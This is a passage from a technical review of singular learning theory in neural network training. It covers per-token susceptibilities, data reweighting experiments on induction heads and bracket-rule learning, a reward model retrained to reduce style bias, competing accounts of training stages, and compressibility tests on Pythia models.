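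$$dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $\chi$. There are far more tokens than heads, so many reweightings would produce the same response, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Singular value decomposition splits χ into patterns, each with a direction $u_k$ among the heads, a direction $v_k$ among the tokens and a strength $\sigma_k$. The solution is then

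$$dh_{\text{opt}}=\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\langle u_k,\,d\mu_{\text{target}}\rangle\,v_k.$$

If the target is the second direction alone, the required change in the data is $v_2/\sigma_2$, so the experimenter only has to reweight tokens by their position along PC2. Weaker patterns require larger changes because the formula divides by $\sigma$. In the original 3-million-parameter model, PC1 accounts for 95.75% of the variance and PC2 for 2.24%. Variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so moving along PC2 takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as moving the same distance along PC1.

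The equation holds only for small changes. The method also assumes that the averages in μ reflect the network's internal structure and that gradient training finds solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call the second assumption a hypothesis. They also measure χ at one finished network and apply the result to new networks from their first training step, when no circuit exists yet. Dividing by a small $\sigma_k$ magnifies any error in the estimate of that pattern. In their later paper on reward models, Wang, Donoway and Murfet warn that a good estimate of χ can give a poor estimate of $\chi^{\dagger}$.

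### Reweighting the induction tokens

For the main experiment, Wang and Murfet measured per-token susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps and computed each token's value on PC2. Strongly negative values mark induction patterns, such as the second and later appearances of a rare biological term. They then trained new models of the same architecture on this text, going through it several times, for up to about 20,000 steps. Each token's loss had a weight that depended on its PC2 value, with a straight line between −2 and 0. They trained four seeds in each of four conditions:

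| Condition | Weight at PC2 of −2 or below | Weight at −1 | Weight at 0 or above | PC2's share of variance (one seed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repress-0x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98% |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.96% |
| Induce-2x | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.88% |
| Induce-4x | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.16% |

The results went in the predicted direction. In the models with extra weight on induction tokens, prefix-matching scores rose earlier and ended higher than in the baseline. The baseline models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the Induce-4x models often had three. Induction heads hardly formed in the Repress-0x models. The scores of the previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The paper plots the change in timing but doesn't give it as a number of steps.

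It is unclear whether the Repress-0x condition delayed the circuit or prevented it, because training stopped at around 20,000 steps. The paper's conclusion states that the circuit did not form at all, but its results section says "almost entirely". Each condition was run with several seeds, which partly answers the objection about reproducibility raised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*.

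Forming the circuit sooner did not make the models better overall. In a comparison of one seed per condition, the baseline had the lowest loss on the original data and Repress-0x the highest. PC2's share of the variance is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. It was lower in Induce-4x than in the baseline, and it fell clearly only when the circuit was missing.

### Susceptibilities or simply more repetition

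A simpler explanation is that a model learns induction sooner when it is trained more on it. The most literal version of this is ruled out, because all sixteen models were trained on the same text and only the loss weights differed. The baseline also made several passes through the text, so repetition cannot explain the differences between conditions.

Quadrupling the weight of a token that completes a repeated pair has much the same effect on learning as showing the model four such tokens. Testing whether susceptibilities add anything would require two controls, one that gives the same weights to tokens chosen by a simple rule, such as Baker and colleagues' test for induction patterns, and one that gives them to random tokens. Wang and Murfet report neither, so their experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that training more or less on repeated pairs is enough to change when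 the circuit forms.

Other evidence makes that explanation plausible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training samples contribute to particular heads. The samples that did most to promote induction heads were highly repetitive, and some looked like garbage. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the gradients of a random 95% of the samples were masked, a test close to the missing random control. Having less to learn from is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the failure in Repress-0x.

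The rule would also need much less compute. Measuring the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, around 500 times the compute used to train the model.

The experiment also tests only part of the formula. Reweighting along $v_2$ should change the weights of tokens at the positive end of PC2, mostly word endings, in the opposite direction, but the experiment left those weights at 1. Weights of 0 and 4 are also not small changes. The equation only connects the data to the heads' expected losses, so predicting that the circuit would form earlier required already knowing that the negative end of PC2 consists of induction patterns.

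The result does support the more modest claim that PC2 has a role in learning, since the circuit needs the tokens at PC2's negative end in order to form.

### Stunting one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to change the spacing fin, the cluster of tokens in long runs of spaces that *Embryology of a Language Model* first described. They chose their edits to the training data by looking at the map of tokens, without using the formula. They regard these edits as sanity checks on whether changes in the data produce matching changes in the susceptibilities.

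To stunt the fin, they replaced each run of spaces with one space, and each run of spaces ending in newlines with one newline. They trained a new model on the edited text and mapped how it responded to the original text. The tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near one end of the body and no longer clearly ordered by run length. Compared with the old model, the new model had slightly higher loss on the original text and nearly the same loss on the edited text, which suggests it had lost little apart from its handling of long runs.

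To grow a fin, the researchers edited the training text so that each closing curly bracket had a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. The model trained on this text had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters, and its loss on the original text barely changed. This is weaker evidence than the stunted fin, because they mapped the new model on the edited text and the original model on the original text. Long runs of brackets are unusual and might stand apart on any model's map. Mapping the original model on the edited text would have settled whether the new fin came from training on that text or only from mapping on it.

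### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

The bracket experiment is a more demanding test because the right change to the data is hard to guess. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to accept or reject sequences of brackets. The training data fit two rules equally well, because every sequence satisfied both or neither. The Nested rule requires every bracket to close properly, as in `(()())`, while the Equal-Count rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. Sequences that satisfy only Equal-Count, such as `))((`, appeared only in a later test. A model that rejects them has learned Nested and gets an accuracy near 1, while an Equal-Count model gets close to 0.

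Both rules can reach a perfect training loss, so patterning acts on their learning coefficients. The free energy of a region of weights is the negative log of its posterior mass, up to a constant. To leading order it is $nL+\lambda\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training sequences, $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. When the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower $\lambda$ by odds of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. For 200,000 training sequences, a difference of 0.5 in $\lambda$ gives odds of about 450 to 1.

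To favour Nested, the target is a lower λ for Nested and a higher one for Equal-Count. Let $\chi^N$ and $\chi^{EQ}$ be the lists of per-sequence susceptibilities for the two solutions, with squared lengths $a$ and $c$ and inner product $b$. For a target of size $\epsilon$, the formula gives

$$dh_{\text{opt}}=\frac{\epsilon}{ac-b^2}\Big((a+b)\,\chi^{EQ}-(b+c)\,\chi^{N}\Big).$$

When $a=c$ this is proportional to the gap $\chi^{EQ}-\chi^N$. Wang and Murfet also assume $b=0$ at this step, but equal lengths are enough.

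The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 of the existing models, then compared the three models with the highest test accuracy to the three with the lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them, as in `))((((`. Choosing the second category took some judgement. The most extreme sequences at that end were correctly nested, but the researchers could not interpret them, so they used the incorrect ones.

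Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each kind, used them to replace some of the other incorrect sequences, and trained 100 models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Mean test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Mostly Equal-Count, some Nested |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | All 100 models learned Equal-Count |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | More models learned Nested |

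Near misses of nesting moved the models away from checking nesting, as the susceptibilities predicted, though one might have expected them to teach it. The two edited datasets also act as partial controls for each other, because both contain extra near misses but they moved the models in opposite directions.

The learning coefficients explain only part of this. On the "almost nested" data, the estimated coefficient rose substantially in Nested models and hardly changed in Equal-Count models, as intended. The "almost equal" data was meant to raise it in Equal-Count models, but it fell in all models, and most in the Nested ones. The gap between the two kinds of model still moved in favour of Nested.

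Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility and the data-refined coefficient can move in opposite directions. The experiment also identified the algorithms only from the models' answers, without locating the heads that carry them out. It therefore shows control over which rule a model learns, but not over a known circuit.

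### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to a much larger model, a reward model trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong. The team trained their reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better.

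Their observables were the losses on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the Easy part, the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. In the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the wrong answer has the richer style. The first target raised the Easy loss by 2 units and lowered the Normal and Hard losses by 1 and 2. A finer target had 15 observables, one for each part in each of five subject areas. Each training pair $j$ then received the weight

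$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where α sets the strength. If the weight was negative, as it was for 5.3% of the pairs under the first target, the team swapped the two answers' labels and used the weight's absolute value. They then trained the reward model again. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds, in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
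|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, accuracy on the Hard part rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), and accuracy on the Easy part fell by about the same amount. Easy accuracy should fall somewhat when a model stops using a shortcut that helps on easy questions. But accuracy on the Normal part, where style gives no clue, also fell slightly, so the model did not get better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but stayed at about 29% on code.

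SteerRM, the closest alternative, suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Its best published gains on the Hard part are 10.3 points, or 13.2 when RM-Bench examples are used to find the features. These gains are for other reward models, so they are not directly comparable.

The team also ran a kind of control that the induction experiment lacks. They reweighted the pairs by length difference alone, at a strength matched to the patterning weights. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4, compared with 1.5 for patterning. The susceptibilities therefore contributed more than a crude preference for short answers, although the team did not tune the strength of the length rule.

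The weights also helped to explain a side effect, a 44.1-point fall in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The team suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, because these had an average weight of only 0.27. After they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy fell by only 13.3 points, and the gain on the Hard part remained. Without new measurements, the same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter version. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

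Wang, Donoway and Murfet chose the first target and its strength by trying several and checking the results on both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. The changes they requested were about as large as the losses themselves, far beyond the range where the linear formula should hold. They therefore use the formula to choose the direction of the change, and treat its usefulness at this strength as an experimental finding.

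The team used only losses of the whole model as observables, computed no susceptibility for any part of the network, and did not look for the heads or neurons that respond to length, so these results are not evidence about circuits. Even these whole-model measurements took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. Targeting a circuit in a model of this size would take more GPU time and require an independent measure of the circuit before and after retraining.

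## Why training passes through stages

Changing the training data can change which circuit forms, but it doesn't explain why a network learns in stages rather than gradually. Singular learning theory offers an explanation for stages in Bayesian learning, where the posterior shifts from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones as the amount of data grows. Networks aren't trained by Bayesian learning, so this explanation applies to them only by analogy. Other researchers derive the stages from the equations of gradient descent, or predict when induction appears from the training settings and the text.

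### How more data changes the preferred solution

The free energy formula that Wang and Murfet applied to the two bracket rules follows from the volume law, by nearly the same calculation as the LLC estimator. For a region of weights with lowest loss $L$, LLC λ and multiplicity 1, the posterior mass after $n$ samples is proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\int_0^\infty x^{\lambda-1}e^{-nx}\,dx\;\propto\;e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda},$$

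and its negative logarithm, the free energy, is

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

Watanabe's full formula also subtracts $(m-1)\log\log n$, where $m$ is the multiplicity, and adds terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows, including one for the prior.

The first term grows in proportion to the data and the second only logarithmically. With little data, a low λ can outweigh a high loss, but with enough data the region with the lower loss always wins. Suppose that solution A is simple and solution B is complex, with a loss 0.01 lower than A's and an LLC 5 higher. The difference in free energy is

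$$F_A-F_B=0.01\,n-5\log n,$$

which is zero when $n/\log n=500$, or at about 4,170 samples. This is the critical sample size.

| Samples | $F_A-F_B$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −24.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | −1.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 0 | Even |
| 4,500 | 2.9 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 7.4 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

The switch is abrupt because the posterior odds between A and B depend exponentially on the difference in their free energies. The posterior mass moves from A to B without having to pass through the weights between them. The smaller terms can change when the switch happens. If the prior gave A's region 20 times as much mass as B's, the switch would come at about 4,510 samples instead.

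A network with many possible solutions could go through a series of such switches, each lowering the loss and raising the LLC. This pattern led Hoogland's team to look for plateaus in the LLC curve.

### A posterior is not a training run

The formula describes how a posterior changes with the number of samples, $n$. It has no term for training steps or a starting point. A posterior compares all settings of the weights at once, however far apart they are. Gradient descent holds one setting at a time and follows the local slope, so it may never reach the region where the posterior is concentrated. The formula therefore doesn't justify treating $n$ as training time, even when a run uses each text only once and the number of texts grows with every step.

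That fails badly for the 3-million-parameter language model. During LM4, when its induction heads formed, the loss fell by 0.40 nats per token, or about 409 nats per text of 1,024 tokens. The LLC gap can't exceed half the number of weights, or 1.68 million, so $n/\log n$ is at most about 4,100 at the crossover. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the posterior would favour the later solution after at most 44,000 texts, but the network had already trained on about 850,000 when LM4 began.

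*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, made an early comparison of the two kinds of transition in 2023, using the toy network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. Chen's team first sampled the posterior for different amounts of data, with ten datasets of each size. The posterior shifted from the pentagon solution to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points, close to their prediction of about 600.

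The smaller terms matter at this scale. Using only the two leading terms with the published losses and coefficients gives about 445 samples, or about 1,010 if the squared error is halved, as in the paper's probability model.

The team then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples. The loss plateaued at the solutions they had already classified, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But they never saw a run switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already prefers the hexagon at 1,000 samples. Some runs moved instead from the pentagon to the 5+ variant, which has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. To leading order, the posterior prefers the hexagon to 5+ for any amount of data, so these runs moved to a solution they could reach rather than the one the posterior favours. Chen and colleagues suggest that a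 long distance between solutions or a high loss barrier can prevent a Bayesian switch in training, or make it very unlikely at any one step.

They therefore proposed only a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, which of the two has more posterior probability also switches at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. The hypothesis doesn't predict when a transition happens during training. The team also made simple-to-complex sequences more likely by starting the runs near high-loss solutions or at weights drawn from the posterior for only 100 samples.

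### A transformer whose learning coefficient falls

The regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained alongside their language model is a harder case for the Bayesian account. Each of its contexts has a hidden task vector $\mathbf t$. The model sees input vectors $x$ with noisy outputs $y=\mathbf t^\top x+\text{noise}$, and has to predict each output from the earlier pairs. The LLC curve divides its training into five stages:

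| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction without context, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many layer-normalization weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

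LR1 resembles the language model's bigram stage because both networks first learn the best prediction they can make from the current token alone. At the end of LR2, the embeddings start to lose dimensions, and several attention heads settle into patterns that no longer depend on the input.

The estimated LLC falls during LR3 and LR4. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. When many of these weights go to zero, the model's prediction depends on only a few dimensions, so many other weights stop affecting the output. Hoogland et al. conjecture that this partly explains the fall.

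A small example shows how it could. Let one normalization weight $g$ feed $k$ later weights, and suppose the best value of every product $gv_i$ is zero. The loss is

$$g^2\,(v_1^2+\dots+v_k^2).$$

Setting all $k$ later weights $v_i$ to zero gives zero loss and imposes $k$ constraints, so the LLC is λ = $k/2$. Setting $g$ to zero also gives zero loss but imposes only one constraint, so λ = 1/2. The two solutions produce the same output, but with ten later weights their LLCs are 5 and 0.5.

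At the same loss, a posterior would favour the collapsed version, but the free energy formula doesn't explain why the collapse comes so late. The model was still improving on typical inputs during LR3 and LR4, so the loss was falling along with the estimated LLC. To leading order, a solution with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every sample size, so the formula never favours the earlier solution.

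Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. The smaller terms in the formula might contribute, but nobody has shown that they do. The fall during LM3 in the language model is even less well understood, because the researchers found no comparable collapse to explain it.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a transition that fits the Bayesian account better. They used a similar regression problem but drew the task vectors from a fixed list of $M$ tasks. A model can then solve the problem in two ways. The general solution is ridge regression, which fits the earlier pairs by least squares while keeping the estimate small:

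$$\hat{\mathbf t}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ contains their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. It works for any task. The specialised solution takes a weighted average of the $M$ listed tasks, and task $\mathbf t_m$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf t_m^\top x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

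It is more accurate on the listed tasks and worse on others, and the model has to memorise the list.

The team trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of different lengths, from a single task up to 32,768, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks. They tested each checkpoint on new tasks to see which solution it was closer to:

| Tasks in the list | Course of training |
|---|---|
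| Fewer than 6 | Straight to the specialised solution |
| 6 and 8 | A partial move towards the general solution first |
| 16 to 128 | First close to the general solution, then to the specialised one |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Reaches the general solution and stays there |

Carroll and colleagues explain the middle rows by a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes over training. A longer list of tasks reduces the specialised solution's advantage in loss, because a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from. It also raises that solution's LLC, since the model has more to memorise. Both changes increase the ratio of the LLC gap to the loss gap, so the critical sample size grows. With a short list, the specialised solution is more accurate and simpler, so training would not be expected to pass through the general one. With a medium list,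 the general solution is simpler and is favoured early in training. With a very long list, the switch to the specialised solution would come after training has ended.

The measurements broadly agree with this. The loss gap shrank as the list grew. The estimated LLC of the specialised models rose past that of the general ones at about the list length where the temporary general solution first appeared. However, the LLC estimates for the specialised models levelled off above 32 tasks, which the team did not expect. They suspect these models only partly memorised the longer lists.

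These results support the direction of the trade-off, but they don't predict the step at which a model switches. The team estimated the LLC only in fully trained models, so the value for the general solution came from models trained on many tasks, not from the models that passed through it. The theory also implies that the general solution should eventually be replaced for any finite list of tasks, but above the threshold it never was. Training may have been too short or the network too small, or gradient descent may follow a different rule.

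Other explanations of these stages don't require a posterior. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Nguyen and Reddy for a related classification task. In that model, a network learns to use the context faster than it memorises, and regularization can later weaken its use of context. Carroll and colleagues also note that their own trade-off doesn't cover grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and later finds a simpler general rule.

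### Stages from gradient descent alone

A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle, moves away along one of those directions, and may then slow down again near another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and they understand it best in deep linear networks.

In the simplest case, a network has to learn a pattern of strength $s$ through the product of two weights, with loss $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, their product $a=uv$ follows

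$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a).$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $a$. Starting from $a_0$, the network has learned half the pattern at time

$$t=\frac{\log(s/a_0-1)}{2s}.$$

With $a_0=0.0001$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches this point at time 1.3 and one of strength 1 at time 4.6. At time 3 the network has fully learned the strong pattern and only about 4% of the weak one, so the loss curve has a plateau between two drops. The plateau arises without noise, a prior or a growing dataset, but it depends on the initial weights. Raising $a_0$ to 0.01 would halve the time the weak pattern takes to reach the same point.

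Deep linear networks move towards lower loss and higher complexity as they train, because each new pattern they learn raises the rank of the matrix they compute. The posterior also moves towards lower loss and higher complexity, so an LLC curve that rises in steps fits both accounts. Neither account predicts the fall in LLC during LR3 and LR4.

One way to tell them apart is to change the optimizer, which doesn't affect the loss or LLC of any solution. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, with a simplified version of Muon. Muon is an optimizer that evens out the size of a matrix update across directions. Under gradient flow, a deep linear network learns one principal component at a time, and a simplified transformer with linear attention grows one head at a time while the others stay near zero. Under the simplified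 Muon, neither model learns one part at a time.

In these models, the stages depend on both the optimizer and the geometry of the loss. The free energy formula cannot account for the difference. The paper predicts something similar in full transformers, but its results are for simplified ones.

### How gradient descent builds an induction head

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to induction. The model receives a list of item–label pairs and must output the label of the item repeated at the end. It has two attention layers with one head each, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights.

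They prove that training moves these weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the exact average gradient, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors doesn't change the data distribution. Such a rotation then doesn't change the average gradient either, so each block of a weight matrix must be a multiple of the identity or of one fixed matrix, or a sum of the two. Zero weights already have this form, and each step preserves it. In an experiment with ordinary stochastic gradients, the final weights had the predicted structure.

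Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it. Another makes the repeated item attend to the label whose preceding item matches. The third copies that label to the output. Training only these three numbers gave almost the same curves as training all 19, though induction appeared slightly sooner.

Muşat and colleagues also prove that the three numbers emerge in a fixed order and that the total time grows with the square of the context length. The initial gradients show how an order can arise. While the copying number is zero, neither of the others affects the output, so copying has to start first. The number that controls attention to the preceding item has no effect until the matching number is also nonzero.

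The small language model developed differently, with its previous-token attention rising before its prefix-matching scores. This is probably because attending to the previous token also helps predict n-grams, which the toy task doesn't contain. The proof therefore explains how an induction head can grow from almost nothing, but not why the model learns bigrams and n-grams first.

### Predicting the timing from the training settings

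Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule in real training runs. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch and context sizes. For each run they fitted straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. For $B$ texts per batch and $C$ tokens per context, the number of updates before that point was approximately

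$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the updates to about 1,800 but raises the tokens to 60 million. Model size made no significant difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well they agree, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which varied enormously between runs.

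The constant doesn't hold for every model. For the 3-million-parameter language model, which trained on about 100 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives around 1,400 steps, but the model's prefix-matching scores began to rise at step 8,500. That model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens instead of about 50,000, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing.

They also varied the share of text stretches containing a repeated bigram, keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. With more repetition, the scores rose more steeply but did not start rising at a significantly different time. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repetition, no induction heads emerged. In the data-reweighting experiments, the rise came earlier when induction tokens had more weight. The two results may not conflict, since more repetition also tended to go with an earlier start in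 the bigram experiment, but it had too few conditions to be sure.

### Where the predictions differ

| Account | What determines the order | What determines the timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Lower LLC first, lower loss later | The number of samples and the ratio of the LLC gap to the loss gap | No conversion from samples to training steps |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Stronger patterns first | The strength of each pattern and the initial weights | Exact results mostly for simplified networks |
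| Muşat and colleagues | A fixed order for the three parts of an induction head | The square of the context length | No other skills to learn |
| Aoyama and colleagues | No prediction | Batch size and context size | A fitted rule without a mechanism |

The last two accounts report different effects of context length. A longer context delays induction in the toy task but reduces the number of updates needed in real text. The toy model gets a training signal only at the final item, so extra pairs make the right label harder to find. A language model learns from every position, so a longer text gives it more tokens and more repetitions to learn from in each update. When training is measured in tokens instead of updates, longer contexts delay induction in real text too, though the delay grows far less than quadratically with context length.

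The free energy account is the most general of the four, because it applies to any two solutions whose loss and LLC are known, but its predictions about when stages occur are the hardest to test. An experiment could keep the data fixed and vary only the scale of the initial weights. The loss and LLC of each solution would then be unchanged, so if the timing of the stages shifted as it does in linear networks, the shift would have to be caused by the path of gradient descent.

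### Skalse's objection and the replies

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) questioned whether theorems about Bayesian posteriors explain the behaviour of trained networks. He mainly criticised the theory's account of generalisation, meaning performance on new data. The theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, where older results already guarantee good generalisation for any learner of limited capacity that minimises its training error. The theory also does not establish which functions a network's weights can easily represent. A contrived polynomial model can satisfy all the theory's assumptions and still generalise badly.

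Murfet separated two questions in his reply. The first is how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, though he listed the difference between the posterior and stochastic gradient descent among the points still to settle. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and he agreed that the theory was far from answering it. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he said the theory's present value lies in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there, so his criticism is not aimed at using the LLC to study stages.

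Some of the theory's defenders took the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent more seriously than Skalse did. One commenter argued that this gap is needed to explain why networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition sometimes memorise instead. Skalse answered that the posterior also gives the memorising solution some probability, so it should appear occasionally. He suggested testing whether memorisation occurs more often than the posterior predicts.

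Another defender said that whether results from the infinite-data limit hold with finite data is an empirical question, and pointed to the toy autoencoder, where the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the formula's error at finite data could be very large in networks with many parameters, perhaps growing exponentially with their number. The toy autoencoder has only 18 parameters, so its success is limited evidence that the formula would work for a transformer with millions.

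### Attempts to connect the posterior to gradient descent

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives strong conditions under which stochastic gradient descent approximates sampling from a tempered posterior, one with an inverse temperature other than 1. The steps must be small, each batch must be a small part of the data, and the gradient noise must vary slowly and be equally strong in all directions. The requirement of equal noise in all directions is doubtful in a degenerate network. If moving the weights in some direction never changes the predictions, every sample's gradient is zero in that direction, and so is the noise.

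Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where degeneracy affects how easily the weights can move. They conclude that if training settles into a local steady state, the weights follow a tempered posterior adjusted for which weights training can reach. They also report experimental support across several models and datasets. The adjustment could allow for a network that never gets from the pentagon to the hexagon, but a steady state late in training doesn't determine the order of the stages before it.

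Other mathematicians study how the weights move. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) starts from the mismatch between Bayesian inference and local search on a fixed dataset, and examines how singularities affect such a search when the learning rate is small. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) connects the equilibrium quantities of singular learning theory to the time a randomly moving system takes to pass from one low-loss region to another. The free energy formula does not include this transition time. However, the result applies to an idealised diffusion at a fixed temperature, whereas the noise in stochastic gradient descent depends on the batch and the current weights.

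## Tests in larger pretrained models

Most of the evidence so far comes from transformers with a few million weights. The reward model with nine billion parameters was far larger, but its measurements involved no circuits. Pythia, a family of public language models, lets researchers look for circuits at a larger scale. Its developers trained the models on the same text in the same order and saved checkpoints throughout training. Two studies used Pythia to compare LLC estimates with compressibility, and clusters of susceptibilities with features found by another method. Neither tested these measurements against an independently identified circuit. Ji and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B, with mixed results.

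### Compressing Pythia models

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. Coarser rounding raises the loss, but a more degenerate network should tolerate more of it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* derives this from the volume law. If neighbouring levels are a distance $h$ apart, rounding $d$ weights can move the model anywhere in a cell with a volume of about $h^d$. The loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$ if the cell fits inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Setting the two volumes equal, with the number of levels proportional to $1/h$, gives the number of bits needed per weight:

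$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

This is only a rough argument, because a cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of the region.

The researchers tested it on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more levels, and over selected ranges of training the relationship was close to linear ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). A second form of compression, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, mostly gave the same ordering. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, the relationship levelled off late in training.

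Both quantities rise during training, so the high $R^2$ is limited evidence of a specific link between them. The LLC estimates increased smoothly with the training step in all but the three smallest models, and the number of levels followed curves of much the same shape. Any measurement that rose steadily would also correlate with compressibility. The paper doesn't test whether the LLC predicts compressibility better than the training step or the loss does.

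The estimates are also far too small for the formula, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a rise of 100 in λ should add only about 0.00000001 bits per weight, too little to detect by changing the number of levels. The researchers list these unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates. Their result therefore supports using the estimates to order the checkpoints of one model, but not treating them as values of λ.

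### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

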